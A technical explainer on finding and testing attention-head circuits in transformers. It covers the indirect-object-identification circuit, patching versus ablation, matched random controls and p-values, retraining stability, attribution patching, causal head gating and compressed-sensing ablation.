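| Head to logits, after removing the name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name movers |

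The name movers attend from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, which reduces the logit difference.

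The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because of the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject). These attend from the last position to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries to reduce their attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads use information that two other types of head write at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked, and in this task they supply the position of the first "John" instead of copying the next token.

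Wang and colleagues then used ordinary activation patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads send. The logit difference was 3.55 with the heads' original outputs. It fell to 2.45 when they inserted the heads' outputs from a sentence with different names in the same arrangement, and to −0.99 when the outputs came from a sentence with the same repeated name but the first two names reversed. The heads therefore send both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more.

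Finally, they removed all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup name movers and other late heads compensated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's heads only at the positions where they have a role, 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs, and mean-ablated the rest. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, leaving 87 percent of the original. However, they kept every MLP intact, and removing all MLPs after the first layer would have lowered the difference to −1.1. The 26-head circuit therefore describes only how information moves between positions.

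A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out harmful heads can hide the absence of helpful ones, because the two omissions cancel. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

To test whether the circuit is complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If it is complete, the two should still perform alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But a search that added heads one at a time to increase the gap found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. One such set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit therefore fails this test,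 and the reason is unclear because the sets found by the search mix heads from several groups.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes the test if removing it changes the circuit's logit difference after some set of other heads has been removed. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowered the difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Each of the 26 heads changed the difference by at least 1 percent of 3.56. The test is lenient because the experimenters chose the set of other heads separately for each head. It also ignores the direction of the change. After 9.9 and 10.0 were removed, removing the name mover 9.6 raised the difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

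### Choosing the second prompt and the metric

The IOI circuit gives a reference for testing how much the choice of second prompt matters. For the clean sentence with the names Mary, John, John, the possible changes include these, adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Names in the second prompt | What differs |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The right answer and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | The right answer, but not its position |
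| Mary, John, Alice | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names, and whether a name repeats |

Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time across 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads.

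The structure of the circuit explains the second result. An S-inhibition head can at best direct attention to the right position, but this corrupted prompt no longer has "Mary" there to copy, whereas a name mover's saved output already contains "Mary". Each prompt pair reveals the heads that handle what changed between the prompts, so testing only one pair can miss a whole group of heads.

Researchers have also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of important tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that this disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a name swap, they attend more to the other name, as expected, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered 104 percent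 of the logit difference after a name swap but only 49 percent after noise. Swapping between ordinary prompts is therefore safer when possible.

Measuring probability can also hide heads. When the second "John" is swapped, the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't be negative, no head can lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was −0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, revealed both negative name movers.

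The logit difference has a different weakness. If a patch damages the model so badly that it scores both names equally, the logit difference in the example rises from −3.56 to 0, which gives a recovery score of 50 percent even though no correct behavior has been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other common metrics, but for this reason they recommend also checking each name's score separately. Here, that check would show that "John" had become less likely without "Mary" becoming the model's clear choice.

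### When patching and ablation disagree

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, applied both methods to TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. It has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between table columns. On a task where the target is $a \cdot b + c$, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of any other head in any layer. Restoring head 2's clean output had its largest effect in layer 6, at 0.228 standard deviations.

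Heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so these are two different components. Ablation ranks the layer 0 head far above the layer 6 head, while patching ranks the layer 6 head higher. Effect sizes aren't comparable between the methods, because the patching effect depends on how strongly the experimenters corrupted the input.

Both rankings can be right because the methods measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which components simply add to a score. If a component contributes $a(x)$ on input $x$, the two interventions change the score on the corrupted input by:

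$$\text{patching: } a(x_{\text{clean}}) - a(x_{\text{corrupted}}), \qquad \text{ablation: } -a(x_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The effect of patching a head depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of zero ablation depends on its contribution on one of them. A head that contributes 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. If a head contributes 3 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, patching its clean output into the corrupted run has an effect of 2.9, and ablating it in that run has an effect of −0.1.

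Khemais also constructs a case where every component looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Two heads each contribute −0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and the sign of their total determines the answer. The total on the corrupted prompt is −1. Patching either head raises it to 0.5 and flips the answer, but ablating either head raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Nothing in this example compensates for the ablation, so disagreement between the methods isn't by itself evidence of self-repair.

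In TabPFN, the layer 0 head may write something that later layers always rely on but that differs little between clean and corrupted inputs. Or it may be part of an AND gate, in which case restoring it alone has little effect. The layer 6 head may carry much of what changed between the inputs, but other components may carry enough of the same information that the model can do without it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation in layer 0 would show whether that head mostly supplies a constant.

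The pattern also depends on the task. When the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16. Restoring the clean outputs of some late heads moved the prediction away from the clean result, with recoveries as low as −25.5 percent. Gupta and colleagues attribute the negative recoveries to a mismatch between the clean output and the rest of the corrupted run.

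Guo and colleagues found a similar disagreement for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, which ranked first on factual prompts in their replacement test but only ninth when they used zeroing. Wrong content evidently did more harm than missing content. To find out what that content was, they varied the second prompt. Replacing the MLP's output had 62 percent less effect when the second prompt asked for the same relation, such as citizenship, but only 20 percent less when it named the same subject. For the attention heads in layer 9, taken together, using the same subject reduced the effect by 79 percent, while using the same relation made little difference.

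## Checking that an ablation result means what it seems to mean

Ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one will always produce a top five. Those five may matter for the task, but a bug, a poor metric, chance or general damage to the network can also put a head at the top. Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* tests one such ranking against each of these explanations.

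Huang's main task is a short version of the copying task. The prompt lists four random common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. The comparison task is arithmetic, with prompts such as "Q: 7+12=". There are 200 examples of each. The checks apply to any model:

1. Test that the code removes exactly the intended head output.
2. Choose a metric that can register small changes.
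3. Split the examples in two, and select heads using only one part.
4. On the other part, compare the selected heads with randomly drawn ones.
5. Measure the same heads' effect on an unrelated task.
6. Repeat the ablation with another replacement value, such as the mean.

Huang carried out the first five, using zero ablation throughout.

### Testing the code

Huang started from existing code that made the mistake described earlier, zeroing a slice after the output projection instead of before it. Across the 144 heads, its scores correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. Because the faulty code ran without errors and produced a normal-looking ranking, Huang added automatic tests to check that an ablation zeroes the requested slice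 of the projection's input and nothing else.

Joint ablations need such tests too. Rai and Ganguly, who studied the transformer that recognizes particle sprays from top quarks, also removed its heads in pairs. The single-head effects below follow from the sums they report, and all figures are drops in the mean logit difference:

| Heads in the same layer | First alone | Second alone | Both, as reported |
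|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In all four pairs of heads, the joint effect equals the second head's effect to three decimal places, which suggests that the code removed only the second head. Rai and Ganguly interpret the low joint effects as redundancy, but removing one of two redundant heads should do little damage, and removing both should do more.

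### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on arithmetic. It got 99.5 percent right on copying. Accuracy that high can fall a long way, but it can also stay the same when the model becomes less confident. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. Removing one of the five heads that Huang later selected lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which would bring the probability down to about 29 percent. The right word can easily still be the model's first choice at that probability.

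Log-probability can also still rise or fall on arithmetic, where its average was −7.44, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700. But it falls whenever the model becomes less certain, so it can't by itself distinguish damage to copying from general damage.

Accuracy slightly above the floor can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested OLMo 1B's copying on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, and the model got 1 percent right. Removing three induction heads lowered this to 0.05 percent, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it to 2.2 percent. The 95 percent loss of accuracy is less decisive than it sounds, because the number of right answers fell from 20 to 1.

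The metric can change the conclusion about where a computation happens. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the metric, the replacement value and the method for scoring connections. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The summaries from two combinations differed 73 percent of the time. Fixing the metric reduced this disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only to 59 percent.

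Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27 percent, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The search finds something real, but different reasonable settings can place the same behaviour in different parts of the network.

### Selecting on one half, testing on the other

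In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. The standard analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this error in a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Several directions in the model's activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

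Ranking heads carries the same risk. Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect, but measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and a drop of 0.1 nats makes the right answer about 10 percent less likely.) The five heads with the largest measured effects would average about 0.11 nats on the data used to select them, but about zero on new data.

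Huang selected five heads on 100 copying examples and measured them on the other 100, where their average effect was 0.412 nats. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so noise can't explain the result. However, Huang used only one split. Several are worth trying because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a popular automated method finds significantly different circuits when researchers redraw the examples from the same distribution.

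The test half protects against chance results only if the experimenter doesn't keep reusing it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. If researchers use the test half to refine their hypotheses over several rounds, it becomes part of the selection data.

### Matched controls

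A reliable effect may still be one that any five heads would have. Huang therefore drew 1,000 random sets of five from the whole model. A further 1,000 layer-matched sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, but none of the selected heads themselves. The average effects on the test half, in nats, were:

| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | 0.586 |
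| Random | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The controls needed no further ablations. Once the experimenter has stored every head's effect, the score of any set is the average of its heads' stored effects. If $k$ of $B$ control sets score at least as high as the selected set, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

$p$ estimates how often a random set would do as well as the selected one. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the selected set as one of the draws, so $p$ can never be zero. None of Huang's control sets did as well as the selected heads in either model, which gives $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

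Suppose a model has 12 heads with these stored effects on the test half:

| Layer | Effects of its four heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.00, −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.00 |

The experimenter had selected the first two heads of layer 0, which average 0.38, the highest of the 66 possible pairs. In 1,000 random draws, the selected pair should come up about 15 times, so $p$ is about 16/1001, or 0.016. But the only layer-matched pair, the other two heads of layer 0, averages 0.32, so most of the effect is common to the whole layer.

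Drawing that one pair 1,000 times would give a meaningless p-value of 0.001, so the experimenter should also count how many different control sets exist. Huang's selected heads in GPT-2 small included three from layer 0 and one each from layers 1 and 11, which leaves 10,164 possible layer-matched sets.

A few random sets of heads aren't enough for comparison, because removing different sets can have very different effects. Xu separately removed nine layer-matched random sets from Pythia 1B, which had a copying accuracy of 4 percent before any removal. Removing one set raised the accuracy to 36 percent. Removing each of the other eight gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28 percent, with an average of 8 percent.

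### When effects don't add up

The shortcut with stored effects assumes that the damage from removing several heads together equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Huang reports that removing one of the five heads does 0.412 nats of damage on average, but reports no joint ablation, so removing all five could do more or less than five times that damage.

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in a text and found four heads in its first layer that attend to the code word. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37. Removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, from 84 to 15 percent. Adding up stored single-head effects would have greatly underestimated the effect of removing this group. In Rai and Ganguly's model, removing the two most important heads, which are in different layers,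 had an effect of 2.57, less than the 3.01 obtained by adding their separate effects.

To support a claim about a group of heads, the experimenter should therefore ablate the whole group at once and do the same with every control set. This takes one pass over the data per set. With 100 control sets, the lowest possible p-value is still about 0.01.

### Testing an unrelated task

Some heads matter for copying only because they matter for every task. To test for this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. On this measure, the selected heads averaged 0.139 nats and random heads 0.011 (p = 0.078). Huang then ran one larger test, planned in advance, with 500 examples per task, and the selected heads' average fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was much larger, at 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

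The heads selected in GPT-2 small (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) also suggest general damage. None is among the IOI circuit's induction heads, which are in layers 5 and 6, although the task is the kind of copying that induction heads do. Zeroing a head in layer 0 changes the input to every later layer. Part of the damage may also come from losing the head's constant output, so mean ablation would be the natural next experiment.

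Arithmetic is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it. In the first run, ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, but the model had given that sum a probability of only 1 in 1,700. This is little evidence about whether the heads support some other ability. A better comparison would be a task that the model does about as well as it does copying.

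### Larger circuits

Li and Subramani tested specificity for larger sets of components in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching every head and MLP and kept the top 10 percent. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then removed whole circuits and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

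Circuits for single examples of a task had much in common. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of the components in an example's circuit with the main estimation method, and 78.4 percent with a second method. When the components were single MLP neurons instead, the figures were only 3.9 and 4.5 percent.

However, the two methods often disagreed. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. Circuits that the main method found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Consistent results from one method therefore don't guarantee that another method would find the same components.

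The circuits were also not very specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with the second method. For circuits made of neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The 0.7 points are weak evidence about attention heads, because the main method strongly favors MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for an addition problem typically includes all 28 of the model's MLPs. In the two Gemma models, the circuits are 93.5 and 98.5 percent MLPs. A model without most of its MLPs probably can't do any of the tasks, and once accuracy is at the floor, it can't be used to tell which circuit mattered more.

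Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLPs chosen at random from outside it. This control can't work properly in Gemma 2 2B, where a circuit often includes more than 20 of the 26 MLPs, leaving too few outside it to match that number.

Li and Subramani also ran a narrower test that avoids removing components the tasks share. For each pair of tasks, they removed only the components that were in every example's circuit for one task but not for the other. Removing addition's components this way eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing its components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

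### Training the model again

A result can pass all of these checks and still hold for only one trained network. The heads within a layer are interchangeable before training and start with random weights, so which head ends up with which function is arbitrary. A second training run may also divide the functions among the heads differently.

Rai and Ganguly trained their 16-head model with five random seeds and found the same six most important heads every time, though their order varied. They take this as evidence that the ranking comes from the task and the data, not from the random starting weights. But runs that divide the work in the same way can still assign it to differently numbered heads. The six heads are two of the four in layer 0, three of the four in layer 1 and one of the four in layer 3, and there are 96 ways to choose heads in those proportions. Even if all five runs had developed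 the same structure, their head numbers would all agree by chance only about once in 85 million times. The runs probably shared something, perhaps their starting weights, so they are weak evidence of what a fresh start would produce.

Xu's code-word model behaved more as expected. Xu trained it six times, and every run learned the task, but Xu's method picked out different heads across runs. In one run they were the four heads in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three of the eight layers. Removing the second run's heads from the first run's model only lowered its accuracy from 84.3 to 83.8 percent.

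In the reverse test, removing the heads with the first run's numbers from the second run's model lowered accuracy from 53 to 25 percent, about as much as removing the second run's own heads. Xu concludes that both runs use these first-layer heads. However, Xu didn't remove other first-layer heads from the second model for comparison, so removing any four heads in that layer might lower accuracy as much.

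Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoid relying on head numbers by matching heads according to their attention patterns. They trained 26 small architectures from scratch, most of them 50 times each. For a head $h$ in run $m$, they look in the same layer of every other run $n$ for the head $h'$ with the most similar attention weights, and average the similarities over the $N-1$ other runs:

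$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\overline{\cos}\big(A_h^{(m)},\,A_{h'}^{(n)}\big)$$

$A$ is a head's table of attention weights on a prompt, and the bar means an average over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores were lower on longer prompts. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps the model's weights from growing too large, raised the scores in the deeper models with almost no change in performance.

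Bali and colleagues compare where heads attend, not what they output, so two heads can score high without doing the same job. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token match almost perfectly even if their OV parts differ. To show that an architecture reliably develops a certain kind of head, an experimenter would have to select heads again in each run, match them by both attention and output, and repeat the ablations with new controls.

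## Scoring all the heads of a large model

Ablating every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations. If the metric is accuracy on GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution to every problem in each evaluation. Testing groups of heads would take far more evaluations, because there are 523,776 pairs and about 9 trillion sets of five. Nobody can test all of these, so researchers have looked for ways to score every head from fewer runs. Most of these methods rely on an assumption about how the effects of different heads combine.

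### One head at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ran the one-at-a-time experiment on an English-to-French translation model. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one. Encoder heads attend within the English sentence, decoder heads attend within the French text written so far, and encoder-decoder heads carry information from the English to the French. The model has 96 heads of each type, 16 in each of six layers.

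They zeroed each encoder head in turn and measured BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those eight raised it. The largest change was a loss of 0.53 points. (At their threshold of p < 0.01, about one head in 96 would pass by chance.)

They then removed all heads but the best one from a single layer. This barely lowered the score for most layers, but the score fell by 13.56 points when they did it to the last encoder-decoder layer. That figure understates the loss, because they chose the best head on the same text they used for the test. When they chose it on one test set and measured the loss on another, the score fell by 18.89 points.

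### One gradient for all heads

The same paper has a cheaper score. Multiply the output $a_h$ of head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. A first-order expansion around 1 estimates the effect of removing the head:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = -\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}$$

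The second step is the chain rule. Backpropagation gives the derivative for every head at once, so the cost is one forward and one backward pass per example, however many heads there are. Michel and colleagues average the absolute value over examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value stops a head's helpful and harmful effects on different examples from cancelling, but a high score then doesn't show whether the head helps or hurts.

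The three-dimensional model from earlier shows how accurate the estimate is. Its loss is 0.17 without normalization and counting only the two names. The logit difference is 1.7, of which head A contributes 2.1 and head B contributes −0.4. The gradient predicts that removing head A will raise the loss by 0.32, but the true increase is 0.75. For head B, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.06, and the true drop is 0.05. The estimate for A is too low because the loss is fairly flat while the right answer has the higher logit and becomes steeper once it doesn't.

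Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of this score, a tenth at a time, without retraining. They could remove 20 percent of the translation model's heads with no noticeable damage, and 40 percent of the heads in BERT, an encoder they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply in both models. The gradient order worked better than ordering heads by their measured single-head effects, even though the gradient only approximates those effects. But neither order accounts for the combined effect of removing many heads, and most of the measured single-head effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

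### Attribution patching and what it misses

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, applies the same expansion to activation patching. The head's output on the corrupted prompt takes the place of zero:

$$\hat{I}_h = \big(a_h(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - a_h(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every head at every position. Patching 1,024 heads separately at each of 1,000 positions would take about a million passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the estimates to rank components, then patch only the top-ranked ones. This identifies components that the gradient overestimates, but misses important ones that it ranks too low.

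A saturated softmax is one cause of such misses. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the right one's score is 10 higher than the other's, which gives it an attention weight of 0.99995. If patching its key lowers its score by 12, the weight falls to 0.12. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.000045, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0005. This estimate is about 1,600 times too small and makes the key look irrelevant.

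Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. However, it corrects only the softmax that the query or key enters directly. A previous-token head affects the prediction through the keys of later induction heads, so if their attention is saturated, AtP\* can still score the previous-token head's own output too low.

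The estimate can also miss a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.9, the total is 0.1. A 5 percent error in the indirect effect changes its estimate to −1.995 and shrinks the estimated total to 0.005. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. The repeated passes helped less on sets of many prompts, because a head's effects rarely cancel in the same way on all of them.

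In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes to find the most important components than any alternative that Kramár and colleagues tried. To check for misses, they also patched random subsets of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with that of the subsets that didn't. The difference gives a statistical upper limit on the effects the ranking missed, provided that effects are roughly additive.

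### Learning which heads to switch off

Gradient descent can also search for a whole set of heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a trained English-Russian translation model and multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$. They wanted to penalize the number of open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. They therefore made the gates random, drawing each from a distribution that gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 with some probability and intermediate values otherwise. The expected number of open gates is a smooth function of the distributions' parameters $\phi_i$, so it can serve as the penalty:

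$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the translation loss. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so it was clear which heads remained.

Voita and colleagues put gates on the 48 encoder heads and removed 38 of them, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, where sentences are short, they removed 44, which lowered BLEU by 0.25.

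These shares are much larger than Michel and colleagues' 20 percent, and retraining is a likely reason. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder but kept training the encoder while the gates closed, and some functions moved to the surviving heads. For example, heads that attended to a neighboring word also began to track grammatical relations. So ten heads are enough for an encoder that has adapted to using ten, but this doesn't show that the other 38 were unused in the original.

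Extra heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the model and kept 26, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model they trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid the problem of adaptation by freezing the model's weights and fitting only the gates, one number between 0 and 1 per head. The objective is:

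$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The penalty uses the function $\sigma^{-1}(g) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$, which rises as a gate opens and is clipped to avoid infinite values. Without the penalty, a gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful or that the gate has no effect. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$ and continue from that fit twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ that pushes gates open and once with a negative $\lambda$ that pushes them closed. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if it stays closed both times, and irrelevant if it opens under the positive $\lambda$ and closes under the negative one. The fits take minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

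Across four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 63 percent of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 26 percent were facilitating. For mathematics, 39 percent were irrelevant and 53 percent facilitating. But which heads had which role depended on the random seed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares over ten seeds were:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
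|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

If two heads supply the same information and the model needs it only once, the penalty can close one head's gate without hurting performance, but the other gate must then stay open. The method labels the first head irrelevant and the second facilitating, and another seed may reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that each suffice for a task and overlap little. Some of the variation between seeds could also come from gates that hadn't fully converged. Either way, "irrelevant" in a single run means only that the model can do without the head while the heads left open in that run stay open.

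They also fitted gates that preserve one version of a task while destroying another. The prompt shows ten worked examples in one version, and states the instruction with one example in the other. They fitted the gates on five tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, and tested them on a sixth. Gates meant to destroy learning from examples reduced accuracy on forming plurals from 98 percent to 0 when the prompt gave examples, but also from 98 to 21 percent when it gave the instruction. With gates meant to do the opposite, accuracy was 0 percent with the instruction and 92 percent with examples. The two abilities evidently rely on partly different heads, but the gates don't always separate them fully. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same two fits to look for heads behind confident errors.

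### Removing random groups

Another way to save evaluations is to ablate many heads in each one and calculate afterwards which of them did the damage. Bair and colleagues do this with compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if evaluation $i$ ablates head $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $y_i$ be the resulting accuracy, and let $\beta_0$ be the baseline. With $M$ evaluations, the estimated effects are:

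$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

This is a Lasso regression. The squared term fits the measured accuracies, assuming that the effects of removing several heads add up. The last term penalizes the sum of the effects' absolute values, which sets most of the effects to zero. The task depends on the heads with the most negative estimates.

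Take a model with six heads that gets 80 percent right when intact, and suppose four evaluations give these results:

| Evaluation | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

Removing head 4 may lower performance by 40 points while removing any other head has no effect. The results would be the same if removing head 2 or head 5 each lowered performance by 40 points and removing head 3 raised it by 40. With $\beta_0$ fixed at 80, both explanations fit perfectly, but the absolute effects add up to 40 points in the first and 120 in the second, so the penalty favors the first. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimates are −38 for head 4 and 0 for the rest.

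Bair and colleagues compared this method with two slower ones on Llama-3.1-8B. One ablates each head once and takes the five whose removal does the most damage. The other, greedy search, removes the head whose loss does the most damage, retests the rest with that head gone, and repeats until it has five. The figures below are the damage from removing the five heads each method found, given as the drop in accuracy in percentage points or, for swearing, the percentage drop in the number of swear words.

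| Method | Evaluations | GSM8K | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random groups | 100 to 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

On GSM8K, the random groups needed about a fiftieth as many evaluations as greedy search. However, the 48.4 comes from a single run and is higher than the average of 40.6 mentioned earlier. The count also excludes the evaluations needed to choose settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying nine combinations of the number of evaluations and the share of heads to ablate, which takes 1,800 evaluations. That is still fewer than greedy search needs, but more than testing every head once. Their best settings differed between models and tasks, so a researcher can't simply reuse them.

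The heads have large effects. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing five of 784 heads lowered GSM8K accuracy from 82.6 to 22.1 percent, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Effects on code were smaller in the Llama models, at 7 to 12 points. The heads also weren't specific to one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found using GSM8K impaired simple arithmetic, and removing five found using arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37 points.

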